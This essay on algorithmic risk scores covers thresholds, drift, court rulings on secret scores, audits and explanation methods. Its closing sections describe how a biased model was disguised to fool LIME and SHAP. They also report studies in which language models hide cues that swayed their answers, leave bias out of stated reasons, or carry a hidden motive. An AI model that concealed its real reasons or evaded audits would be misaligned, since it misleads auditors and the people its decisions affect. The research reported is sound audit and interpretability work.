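An institution that can't equalise error rates can still make the errors less harmful by changing what happens to people it flags. Suppose every flagged defendant in Broward spent 12 months longer in jail than an unflagged one. Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants, because $12 \times (0.45 - 0.23) \approx 2.6$. If a flag led to an offer of job training instead, the same error rates would mean that a larger share of Black defendants got an offer they didn't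 need.

### The price in a threshold

Let $C_F$ be the cost of wrongly flagging someone and $C_M$ the cost of missing someone. For a person with risk $r$, flagging has an expected cost of $(1-r)C_F$ and not flagging has an expected cost of $rC_M$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$r > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 50 per cent. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, it should be 25 per cent. By the same calculation, a platform that removes posts with at least an 80 per cent chance of breaking its rules is treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation, even if nobody there chose that ratio.

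The Broward counts show how much the result depends on the weight given to each type of error. The table below combines the errors for both races in Flores and colleagues' data and gives each false flag a weight of 1.

| Who gets a flag | False flags | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 0.5 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high scores | 923 | 881 | 1,364 | 1,804 | 3,566 |
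| High scores only | 272 | 1,687 | 1,116 | 1,959 | 5,333 |

Raising the threshold spares 651 people a false flag and misses another 806 whom police later arrest. This is worth doing only if a miss is less than about 0.8 times as bad as a false flag. Data about defendants cannot settle how bad a false flag is compared with a crime.

Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false flag. The threshold for flagging is 28 per cent at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6 per cent at a ratio of 15. Even the low-risk defendants in Broward had re-arrest rates of about 30 per cent, so either ratio would justify flagging nearly everybody. A ratio like 15 might make sense for murder, but the COMPAS label also covers minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. An agency that borrows a ratio should check that it refers to the same kind of crime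 as the label.

### Who should set it

Northpointe's software sorted scores into low, medium and high, and its guide told agencies that supervisors take more interest in medium and high scores. A county that adopts those categories unchanged lets a company decide how many harmless people the county will treat as dangerous. Developers can say how many errors each threshold would produce, but they have no special insight into how a month in jail compares with a burglary. Judges have a better claim to make that comparison, but if each judge weighs the two harms differently, defendants with the same risk will be treated differently for no good reason.

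A legislature, or an agency that has to explain its decisions to one, should therefore set the threshold. It should publish the threshold, the relative weight this gives to false positives and false negatives, and the number of each kind of error it expects in each group, followed by the actual numbers every year. This also divides responsibility sensibly. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that calibration by group is a property of a score that doesn't depend on any later decision. The developer can therefore answer for calibration, while whoever set the threshold answers for the false positives and false negatives.

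Elected politicians may well set thresholds badly. The public hears when a released defendant kills someone, but nobody can identify the detainees who would have caused no harm if released. This pushes politicians to lower the risk score at which defendants are detained. Publishing an estimate of how many people are wrongly flagged would help a little, while leaving the choice to a vendor would only hide the problem. Publication can also help people evade a system, so a platform fighting spammers could reasonably give its exact threshold to a regulator and publish only the error rates.

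Some systems need several thresholds. Michigan's prisons have four security levels for the general population, according to Cartwright, so the new classification system needs three. The promised 30 per cent gain in accuracy doesn't show where the department will set them.

### Drift and local validation

A risk threshold of 25 per cent makes sense only while the risk estimates remain accurate. Suppose a court starts sending text reminders and missed hearings fall from 20 to 12 per cent. The score may still rank defendants as well as before, but it now overstates the risk for most of them, so the court will flag people whose actual risk is below the threshold.

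This kind of decay is common. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, attributes it to changes in patients, disease rates, record-keeping and clinical practice, and adds that doctors' reactions to a model can worsen it. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) measured the effect in lending models tested on later data. Predicted risks were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adjusting the scale cut this to between 0.5 and 3 points, but the adjustment used outcomes from the later period, which a lender would not have had at the time.

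A risk score can lose more accuracy when it is moved to a new place than it does over time. Pennington County, South Dakota, began using the Public Safety Assessment in 2018, and most earlier studies elsewhere had found that it predicted well. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) checked it against 4,570 local cases and found that Native American defendants with higher scores for missing court were less likely to miss it.

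| Score for missing court | White defendants who attended every hearing | Native American defendants who attended every hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 84% | 43% |
| 6 (highest risk) | 53% | 60% |

Among Native American defendants, a judge who trusted the score would have been strictest with those who were more likely to turn up to court. No impossibility theorem requires a score to fail this way. Native Americans are about 10 per cent of the county's population but half of its jail population, so the failure affected the group the county most wanted to help.

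The study had to leave out most cases, including everyone given money bail, and the pandemic disrupted the courts during the study period. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is bad enough that the county should act on it. Zottola and colleagues advised against using the backwards score to set release conditions, and suggested using it only to offer people voluntary help with getting to court. The score for new arrests did better, with fair accuracy overall and no sign that it meant different things for the two groups. National guidelines recommend a local validation about every five years, but Pennington's came out more than six years after the county started using the tool.

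Pretrial risk assessment performed better in New Mexico. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases there and found that the share of defendants who missed hearings rose steadily from 10 per cent at the lowest score to just over 51 per cent at the highest. On a measure of how well the assessment ranked defendants by risk, where chance gives 0.5, it scored 0.71 for missed hearings, 0.68 for new crime and 0.58 for violent crime. About seven in eight people flagged for violence had no new violent charge.

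The ranking measure can't show whether a score means the same thing everywhere. It was about 0.70 for missed hearings in both judicial districts studied, although 35 per cent of defendants missed a hearing at the Santa Fe court and 18 per cent at the Los Lunas court. Before using the same threshold at both courts, the state should check how often people with each score miss hearings at each court.

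Severson and colleagues recommended that New Mexico keep using the assessment, but they couldn't test it by race because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6 per cent of the sample. The gap is serious because Severson and Ferguson had earlier found, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, that the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants in the county, which includes Albuquerque. California's SB 36 requires such a test. Sonoma County's validation report (2023) quotes the law as defining validation to include measuring any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. Before New Mexico could run the same test, its courts and jails would have to record the race of the people they score.

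## Getting past secrecy in court and through audits

Researchers could measure the Public Safety Assessment's errors in South Dakota and New Mexico because they had thousands of case records. A defendant has only his own record, and often can't see how the software turned it into a score. How much he can find out depends on what he asks for and what a court will order disclosed.

### State v. Loomis

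The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on a secret risk score. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser driving offences. The state dropped the other three, but under the plea deal the judge could still consider them.

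The presentence report included Loomis's COMPAS risk scores and warned judges against using such scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor asked the judge to use the scores for sentencing anyway, and the judge cited them in refusing probation. The two sentences totalled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused, saying that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

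On appeal, Loomis made three claims under the right to due process, which guarantees fair legal procedure. He first argued that courts must sentence people on accurate information and that he couldn't check a secret formula. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers in it, including his 12 earlier arrests. This only partly answers his claim, because if the true number of arrests had been 8, he could have corrected it but couldn't have found out whether the correction changed his score or whether COMPAS gave arrests far too much weight.

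Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, because it predicts how groups behave. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence. It noted that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having been violent. But it thought that considering the score with other evidence gave the judge a fuller picture of the person.

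The third claim was that COMPAS took gender into account. Loomis thought it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared each man with other men. These methods would have opposite effects on a man's score, because he looks less risky compared with other men than with everyone. Nobody in court could tell which method COMPAS used, because Northpointe kept it secret. The court still approved the use of gender because it decided this made the scores more accurate, even though it didn't know how COMPAS used gender.

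The court upheld the sentence 7–0, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reported, but it limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it doesn't determine the answer. In practice these questions overlap, since a judge who thinks supervision is unsafe will usually choose prison. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

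Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must now state these limits, along with five warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
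- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Agencies must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge learns from the warnings that the score could be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Two careful judges could therefore discount the same score very differently.

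Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The court had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief about COMPAS, although the lawyers on both sides could answer few questions about how it worked. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get."

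Loomis then petitioned the US Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its views in March 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The Court declined to hear the case that June, so there is no national ruling on the question.

### A score that may not be decisive

Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' right to due process. One problem is that the ruling seems to allow a score only where it does not change the sentence, in which case the report could have left it out. A score that does change the sentence is decisive for that defendant, who needs a proper chance to challenge it.

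States pay for risk scores because they expect them to change some decisions, and among the thousands of people sentenced with a COMPAS report, there are probably some whose sentence the report changed. In any single case, the court could reply that evidence often just confirms what a judge already thinks, as when a judge who is 80 per cent sure that prison is right becomes 90 per cent sure. At present the only way to identify the cases where the report changed the sentence is to ask the judge, who has an obvious reason to defend it. Judges could instead write down a provisional sentence before opening the report, so that an appeal court could see what changed.

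### Seeing your own assessment

The defendant in the Kansas Court of Appeals case *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017) got further than Loomis by asking for less. Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due for probation. A questionnaire called the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) rated him high risk. Under state law, the judge could order supervision by community corrections, rather than by ordinary court officers, only if the LSI-R rated the person moderate risk or above.

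Walls's lawyer objected that Walls had no violent record and no drink or drug problem, and asked to see the whole assessment. The lawyer got only the cover page, which gave scores under general headings. The law entitled the defence to "diagnostic reports", but the trial judge decided this meant medical reports.

The appeal court disagreed. It held that the assessment was part of the presentence report, which the defence had a right to see. Withholding it also violated due process, because the law made the judge depend on the score and Walls had no way to challenge its accuracy. The court cancelled the sentence and ordered the trial judge to let Walls see the questions, the answers and the points for each before sentencing him again. Walls hadn't asked for any proprietary material, so the court excluded it from the order.

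The ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind other Kansas courts. Its usefulness also depends on the tool. The LSI-R adds up points from 54 items, so the points for each answer show almost exactly where the total came from. A list of answers to COMPAS questions doesn't show how the score was calculated, which was the problem Loomis faced.

### A duty to check the tool

Jeffrey Ewert won part of his case in Canada without seeing the formulas behind the tools used to assess him. Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The prison service had used five tools to assess whether he was a psychopath and how likely he was to reoffend. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners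 is as accurate as possible.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada found by seven votes to two that the service had broken this duty. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000, but it did no research to check them and kept using the tools in decisions about security levels and parole. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate record-keeping, such as writing down the right test score.

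Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he couldn't show that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Even his own expert, Stephen Hart, couldn't say whether the cultural bias was slight or profound. The burden of proof was different for his statutory claim, where the prison service had to show that it had made a reasonable effort to check its tools, and Ewert didn't have to prove a fault that only the prison service had the data to find. A legislature that wants prisoners to be able to challenge scores should therefore put a duty like Canada's in statute.

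The remedy was modest and slow. The court declared that the service had broken the law but did not ban the tools. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, officials answered Ewert's original complaint by promising to seek an outside opinion but never sought one. They closed the complaint in 2005 and told him they would review the tools. Two courts relied on that promised review when they dismissed an earlier case he had brought, but the service never completed the research.

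### What to ask for

Together, the three cases suggest what a defence lawyer should request before sentencing, starting with the items that are hardest to refuse:

1. The completed questionnaire, with every answer and the points for each.
2. The version of the software, the cut-offs between low, medium and high, and the group with which it compared the defendant.
3. Any study that tested the tool on local people, with error rates by race and sex, or a written statement that no such study exists.
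4. A new score with any disputed facts corrected. This shows whether a mistake mattered without revealing the formula.
5. The formula or source code, for a defence expert to examine under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it.

A judge who can't follow the answers can appoint an independent expert, examine the secret material in private, or accept the kind of brief that Wisconsin's court turned down. If an agency can't produce the third item, the judge has good reason to give the score little weight.

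### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies and agencies usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the software and that the people it scores would learn to game it.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts in criminal cases should not give developers a special privilege to withhold trade secret evidence from defendants. A defendant is not a competitor, and a protective order can stop the material from reaching one. In a passage that Cofone and Strandburg quote, Wexler writes that disclosure under such an order is "hardly guaranteed to produce the adverse results for innovation" that some developers predict. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court took this approach when it ordered the maker of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, to let defence experts inspect the source code under a protective order.

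European law now has a similar procedure. An Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the firm that made the assessment would not properly explain it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-203/22) that a firm claiming trade secrecy in such a dispute must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

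The innovation argument is also weaker when the customer is a government. Cofone and Strandburg point out that if an agency commissions custom software, the contract already pays for the development. They add that trade secrets normally last only until a competitor works out how the product was made. Outsiders can rarely do that with a scoring system, because each person sees only their own result. The secret can therefore last much longer than the developer needs to recover its costs.

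The gaming argument holds only under four conditions. The proxy must be loose enough to leave room for cheating, people must be able to change what it measures, the change must be easy, and it must improve their score without improving what the institution cares about. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants committed staff. If it looks for applicants who have volunteered once for ten hours, many will do so just to get the job, but hardly anyone would volunteer ten hours a week for five years for that reason.

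Most of what goes into COMPAS is criminal history, which a defendant can't change. The interview also covers topics like drug use and criminal friends, which a defendant can easily lie about. That is a reason to verify the answers, or perhaps to hide the weights of a few questions, but not to hide the rest.

### When secrecy should count against the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg offer a way to decide which claims of secrecy to believe. They start by treating an agency that uses such software as an agent of the public, which has delegated power to it. They extend this to private employers, lenders and landlords, because laws such as those against discrimination give them duties to the public. In each case the public sees the decisions but not the choices behind them.

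An agent in this position may put its own interests first. A court agency, for example, may focus on preventing the errors it gets blamed for, as politicians may when they set thresholds. Secrecy makes this hard to detect. The agency also has little incentive to disclose, because it bears the embarrassment while the public gets most of the benefit. Cofone and Strandburg think nobody should take officials' word about the dangers of disclosure, but they don't assume that officials are dishonest.

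One proposal is to start with the error profile, meaning how often the system makes each kind of error in each group. Publishing it doesn't help anyone game the system or copy the software. If errors are rare in every group, there is little reason for suspicion. If errors of both kinds are common, the software contains little worth protecting. Between these extremes, a lopsided profile or a gap between groups should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure. The decision-maker must then justify the pattern or reveal more, in stages, to the public where that is safe and otherwise to an auditor, regulator or court. A decision-maker that can't produce an error profile has failed the minimum standard.

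Predictive policing is a good test of the presumption. PredPol, a program that marked places where it expected crime, had false positive figures of 99.4 to 99.9 per cent, depending on the type of crime, in an analysis that Cofone and Strandburg cite. They say that police departments complain if the software misses a crime but not if it wrongly flags a place, and the people who live there have no say. The presumption would clearly apply. The vendor could object that burglars would avoid the marked streets, but this is plausible only for current maps. It therefore seems sensible for the police to publish old maps, error rates and data sources, and to show the formula only to an auditor.

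The figures are less damning than they look, though. Suppose a town has 1,000 blocks, burglars strike five of them each night, and the software flags 50 blocks and gets one right. Then 98 per cent of its flags are wrong, yet 50 blocks chosen at random would include a burgled one only about once every four nights. Predictions of rare events produce many false alarms even when the designer is honest. Differences in base rates also produce gaps between groups, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The presumption would therefore apply to many tools, and Cofone and Strandburg don't say how large a gap should trigger it. The presumption would still be useful, because an agency with a good explanation could give it.

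A more serious weakness is that an error profile can show no bias even when the label is a poor measure of the goal. Cofone and Strandburg write that if two groups have the same profile, it is reasonable to conclude that the proxy is unbiased. That is true only if someone has measured the errors against the goal rather than the proxy. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs almost equally well for Black and white patients, so a profile based on cost would have raised little suspicion. Cofone and Strandburg suggest disclosing early what the system is designed to predict. That disclosure should be compulsory from the start, whatever the error profile shows. Someone other than the agency should also check the profile.

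### What each kind of audit can find

An auditor needs different access for different questions.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to query the system with invented cases | Whether changing one input, such as an address, changes the output | How often real cases resemble the invented ones, and any special behaviour during tests |
| Outcome data | Error rates, calibration and gaps between groups | Why the errors happen, and faults in the labels |
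| Source code | Programming mistakes, forbidden inputs and departures from the documented rule | Much of how a trained model behaves, which depends on its weights |
| The code, model and training data | A poor choice of label, missing groups, and whether a simpler model would do as well | How officials use the output, and events that nobody recorded |

Querying a system is often enough to answer a narrow question. The argument about gender in Loomis's case might have been settled in an afternoon by entering his answers once as a man's and once as a woman's, then comparing the scores. A higher score for the man would have supported Loomis's account, while a lower one would have supported the state's. An auditor who relies on queries has to watch for cheating, though. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road, and a software vendor could do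 something similar.

ProPublica's study of COMPAS used outcome data, so it needed no help from Northpointe, the tool's developer. Inspecting source code can reveal other problems. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to let a defence expert inspect the source code of its DNA software, and the expert found that the program discarded some data in ways its users might not notice. Outcome data would probably not have exposed this, because a laboratory seldom learns for certain whose DNA was in a sample.

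Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to examine a model's internals, along with its code, training data and documentation. Full access is the only option in the table that lets an auditor retrain the model on a different label and see who moves across the threshold. It is also the most expensive and hardest to obtain. An agency should write the auditor's right of access into the purchase contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

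Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors are agents too. An auditor who depends on the vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or court can reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and making the vendor pay for the audit.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Sometimes an agency has a good reason to keep a rule secret. A tax office, for instance, can't announce exactly which returns it will audit. People may still worry that officials bend the rule for friends or enemies. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains how an agency can use cryptography to prove that this hasn't happened while keeping the rule secret.

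1. Before making any decisions, the agency writes its rule as a program $P$ and picks a long random number $r$. It publishes a commitment, $c = H(P, r)$, where $H$ is a function that scrambles its input into a short string. Nobody can work out $P$ from $c$, and the agency can't find a different rule that fits the same $c$. The commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see.
2. For a person with data $x$, the agency calculates the decision $y = P(x)$. It also issues a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics showing that the rule in the envelope turns $x$ into $y$ while revealing nothing else about the rule.
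3. The person, or an organisation helping them, checks the proof with public software. If the decision doesn't follow from the committed rule, the agency has no practical way to produce a valid proof.
4. If a dispute reaches court, the agency shows the judge $P$ and $r$ in private. The judge's expert recalculates $c$ and confirms that this is the rule the agency used, not a tidier version written for the trial.

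The same method could help with New York City's school admissions. Cofone and Strandburg report that officials keep details of the lottery secret, citing trade secrecy and the risk of gaming. An official could keep drawing random numbers until a favoured child won. To prevent this, the city could commit to a secret number before applications close, then combine it with numbers from a later public draw.

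Cryptographic commitments can prove that an agency applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule is fair. An agency could commit to a racist rule and apply it faithfully. The proof also doesn't show that the input $x$ is true, so a wrong arrest record would produce a valid proof of a wrong score. The method covers only what the agency can write as a program, which excludes a judge's discretion. It suits lotteries, audit selection and automatic eligibility rules much better than sentencing.

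### Canada's published visa assessment

Canada publishes more about its government algorithms than most countries do. Departments fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire on topics including personal data, effects on people's rights, human oversight and ways to complain. The weighted answers place each system at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. The immigration department has published an assessment of the software that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, along with a review by the National Research Council.

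*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit and found three mismatches. The documents present the system as transparent, but applicants couldn't tell how officials had judged them and inferred the likely criteria from other people's cases. The documents describe one procedure for everybody, but applicants' experiences varied with their nationality and their country's place in the world. And the assessment barely covers waiting, which applicants experienced as a harm in itself because it disrupted their plans and their families' lives.

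Reddit users are not a representative sample, and people with bad experiences may post more. Many applicants can't tell whether the sorting software, an officer or another program caused a delay. The department has used a separate tool called Chinook since 2018 to summarise files for officers, and lawyers have complained that the resulting refusals are generic. The study is therefore weak evidence that the sorting software treats people badly, but better evidence that the published documents don't answer applicants' questions.

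That is partly because the questionnaire serves officials and auditors, who want to know whether the department has assessed the risks. A refused applicant wants to know what went wrong and whether it is worth applying again. The department could test its documents by giving them to a few dozen refused applicants and asking what they would change in a new application.

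## Explaining a single decision

When a refused visa applicant asks why, an official could answer in three ways. The official could describe the computation, meaning which facts went into the software and how it combined them. The official could also give a counterfactual, explaining what would have had to be different for the result to change, or a justification, explaining why the facts are a good enough reason to refuse.

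Software can help show how a decision was computed and what would have changed it, but the institution has to justify it. Calvin Alexander could learn from a complete account of TIGER's arithmetic how much his age at first arrest counted, but not why Louisiana should keep him, a nearly blind 70-year-old, in prison because of it.

An appeal court mainly needs the official's justification, plus enough of the computation to confirm that the stated reasons match what happened. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the computation. The person affected often benefits most from the counterfactual, because it shows which facts are worth disputing. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that revealing how an algorithm works is not the best way to make procedures fair or decisions contestable.

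### A score that anyone can work out

If a model is simple enough, one page is enough to show how it calculated a result and how different facts would have changed that result. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk of missing court by adding up published point values. Dana, an invented defendant, has an earlier conviction, had another charge pending when police arrested her, and missed one hearing last year.

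| Fact | Possible points | Dana's points |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence | 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| Any missed hearing before that | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

A published rule converts the total into a score from 1 to 6. Totals of 3 and 4 both give a score of 4, and a total of 2 gives a score of 3. Dana's lawyer can see that disputing the pending charge alone won't help, because a total of 3 would still give Dana a score of 4. Proving that the missed hearing was a clerical error would lower her score. The court still has to justify how it treats people who score 4.

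### Whether complex models predict better

Most of the evidence on reoffending suggests that giving up this readability does not improve predictions, though agencies usually expect it to. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to predict whether Broward County defendants would reoffend, given seven facts about each. According to *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints* (2026), the participants were right 62.1 per cent of the time on average, against 65.4 per cent for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

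People often describe this result as two facts predicting as well as the 137 items in the COMPAS questionnaire. Equivant replied that only six inputs feed the risk score. If so, the result is weaker evidence against complex models than it appears, but the secrecy seems harder to justify, since a formula with six inputs could probably fit on a page.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build readable models instead. One of her example models predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no re-arrest for everyone else and is about as accurate as COMPAS.

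In a 2020 reply to Dressel and Farid, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that algorithms did beat people under more realistic conditions, such as when participants did not learn after each guess whether they had been right. This is a good argument for using a formula, but not for using a complicated one. *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling* also compared its readable model with black-box models on 6,172 Broward defendants. The readable model adds up a separate contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs. It scored 0.71 on the ranking measure used in the New Mexico study, and the black-box models scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

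Most of this evidence comes from one county's records, and a few columns about age and criminal history may contain little that a complex model would find and a simple one would miss. A vendor with richer data might do better, but should have to prove it on new cases before a court accepts a score whose calculation nobody can follow. Platforms and armed forces can't use a simple points table instead, because it can't interpret a sarcastic post or a drone video.

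### Explanations added afterwards

An institution with an unreadable model can use a second program to explain its outputs. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe them, both treat the model as a function $f$ and look for a simple weighted sum $g$ that behaves like $f$ for cases close to the one in question, $x$. They make many altered copies $x'$ of the case, run each through the model, and choose the $g$ that minimises

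$$\sum_{x'} \left[f(x') - g(x')\right]^2 \pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that count as close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. LIME sets both by rule of thumb, while SHAP sets them so that the result follows a game-theory rule for dividing credit among team members.

The toy risk score described earlier shows how SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs. The score gives a 20-year-old with three prior arrests a 59.9 per cent chance of re-arrest. Suppose SHAP compares this person with a 40-year-old who has one prior arrest.

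| | One prior arrest | Three prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 23.1% | 35.4% |
| Aged 20 | 45.0% | 59.9% |

Changing the age first adds 21.9 percentage points and changing it after the arrests adds 24.5, so its share is the average, 23.2. Changing the arrests first adds 12.3 points and changing them after the age adds 14.9, so their share is 13.6. The two shares add up to the full 36.8-point difference.

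The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the comparison someone chose. A comparison with another 20-year-old would attribute nothing to age and everything to the arrests. An agency that didn't want to discuss age could choose a comparison group of the same age.

Counterfactuals leave similar room for choice. If the court flags anyone above 50 per cent, it could truthfully tell this defendant that he would have avoided the flag with one prior arrest instead of three, or that he would have avoided it if he were 29. A fair rule would be to report the smallest change in each fact that would have been enough on its own, including facts the defendant can't change.

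### A racist model with innocent explanations

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could hide a system's use of race from LIME and SHAP. They started with a classifier that used only race, rating every African American defendant in the COMPAS data high risk and everyone else low risk. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP create often don't resemble real people's records, so the researchers trained another model to detect them. The finished system used race for records that looked real and an irrelevant, made-up feature for those that looked altered.

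LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature as the most important for every defendant in the test set, while the system kept making exactly the same racist predictions. The trick worked less well on SHAP, where it displaced race from first place for 84 per cent of defendants and the system's predictions matched the original classifier's 91 per cent of the time.

An audit that compared real decisions by race would expose this fraud. A developer could hide a smaller bias more easily, though, so a regulator shouldn't accept a vendor's LIME or SHAP charts as proof that a model ignores race. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack, but checking the real decisions is still safer.

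### Reasons written by language models

Language models can give reasons for their outputs in fluent English, and many write out a "chain of thought" before answering. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

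Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. A typical hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was higher this time, at 74.8 per cent, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. Marking the same cases by a different method raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent, so the exact rates mean little unless the method is also reported.

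A rougher keyword count in the same study matters more to anyone who receives a decision, because an applicant normally sees only the final answer. About 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An institution that relies on such a model should therefore keep the reasoning text and let a forum read it.

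In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks closer to real decisions, using invented loan and university applications and realistic CVs. They changed one detail at a time and looked for details that shifted decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people with minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, it cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4 per cent of the time.

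An average effect of 3.7 points doesn't prove that religion decided any one application, because a model can give different answers to nearly identical text. To investigate a single refusal, an auditor could run that person's application a few hundred times with the sentence about religion and a few hundred times without it. The difference between the two approval rates would show how much religion mattered in that case, whatever explanation the model gave.

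Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, applied a similar idea to individual reasoning steps. They restarted small models 50 times from each step of a mathematics solution and counted how often they reached the same answer. In one solution, the model appeared to check its own work in two steps that read almost identically. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models that read the text were fairly poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

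*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that departed from a source text they were told to follow. In 65.1 per cent of cases, Claude argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. These results may not hold for models released since.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a cue missing from a model's stated reasoning may mean only that the reasoning is incomplete, perhaps because the model had limited room to write. This is a fair defence against a charge of deception, but a refused applicant still can't dispute a reason that the explanation leaves out.

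### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by examining its internal calculations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model turns a snapshot of these calculations into a sentence, and another copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from the sentence alone. Training rewards sentences that allow an accurate rebuild.

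Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Investigators who used the sentences usually failed to find the motive, but they succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent without the sentences. The sentences sometimes describe things that were never in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for themes across many of them and tries to confirm findings by other means.

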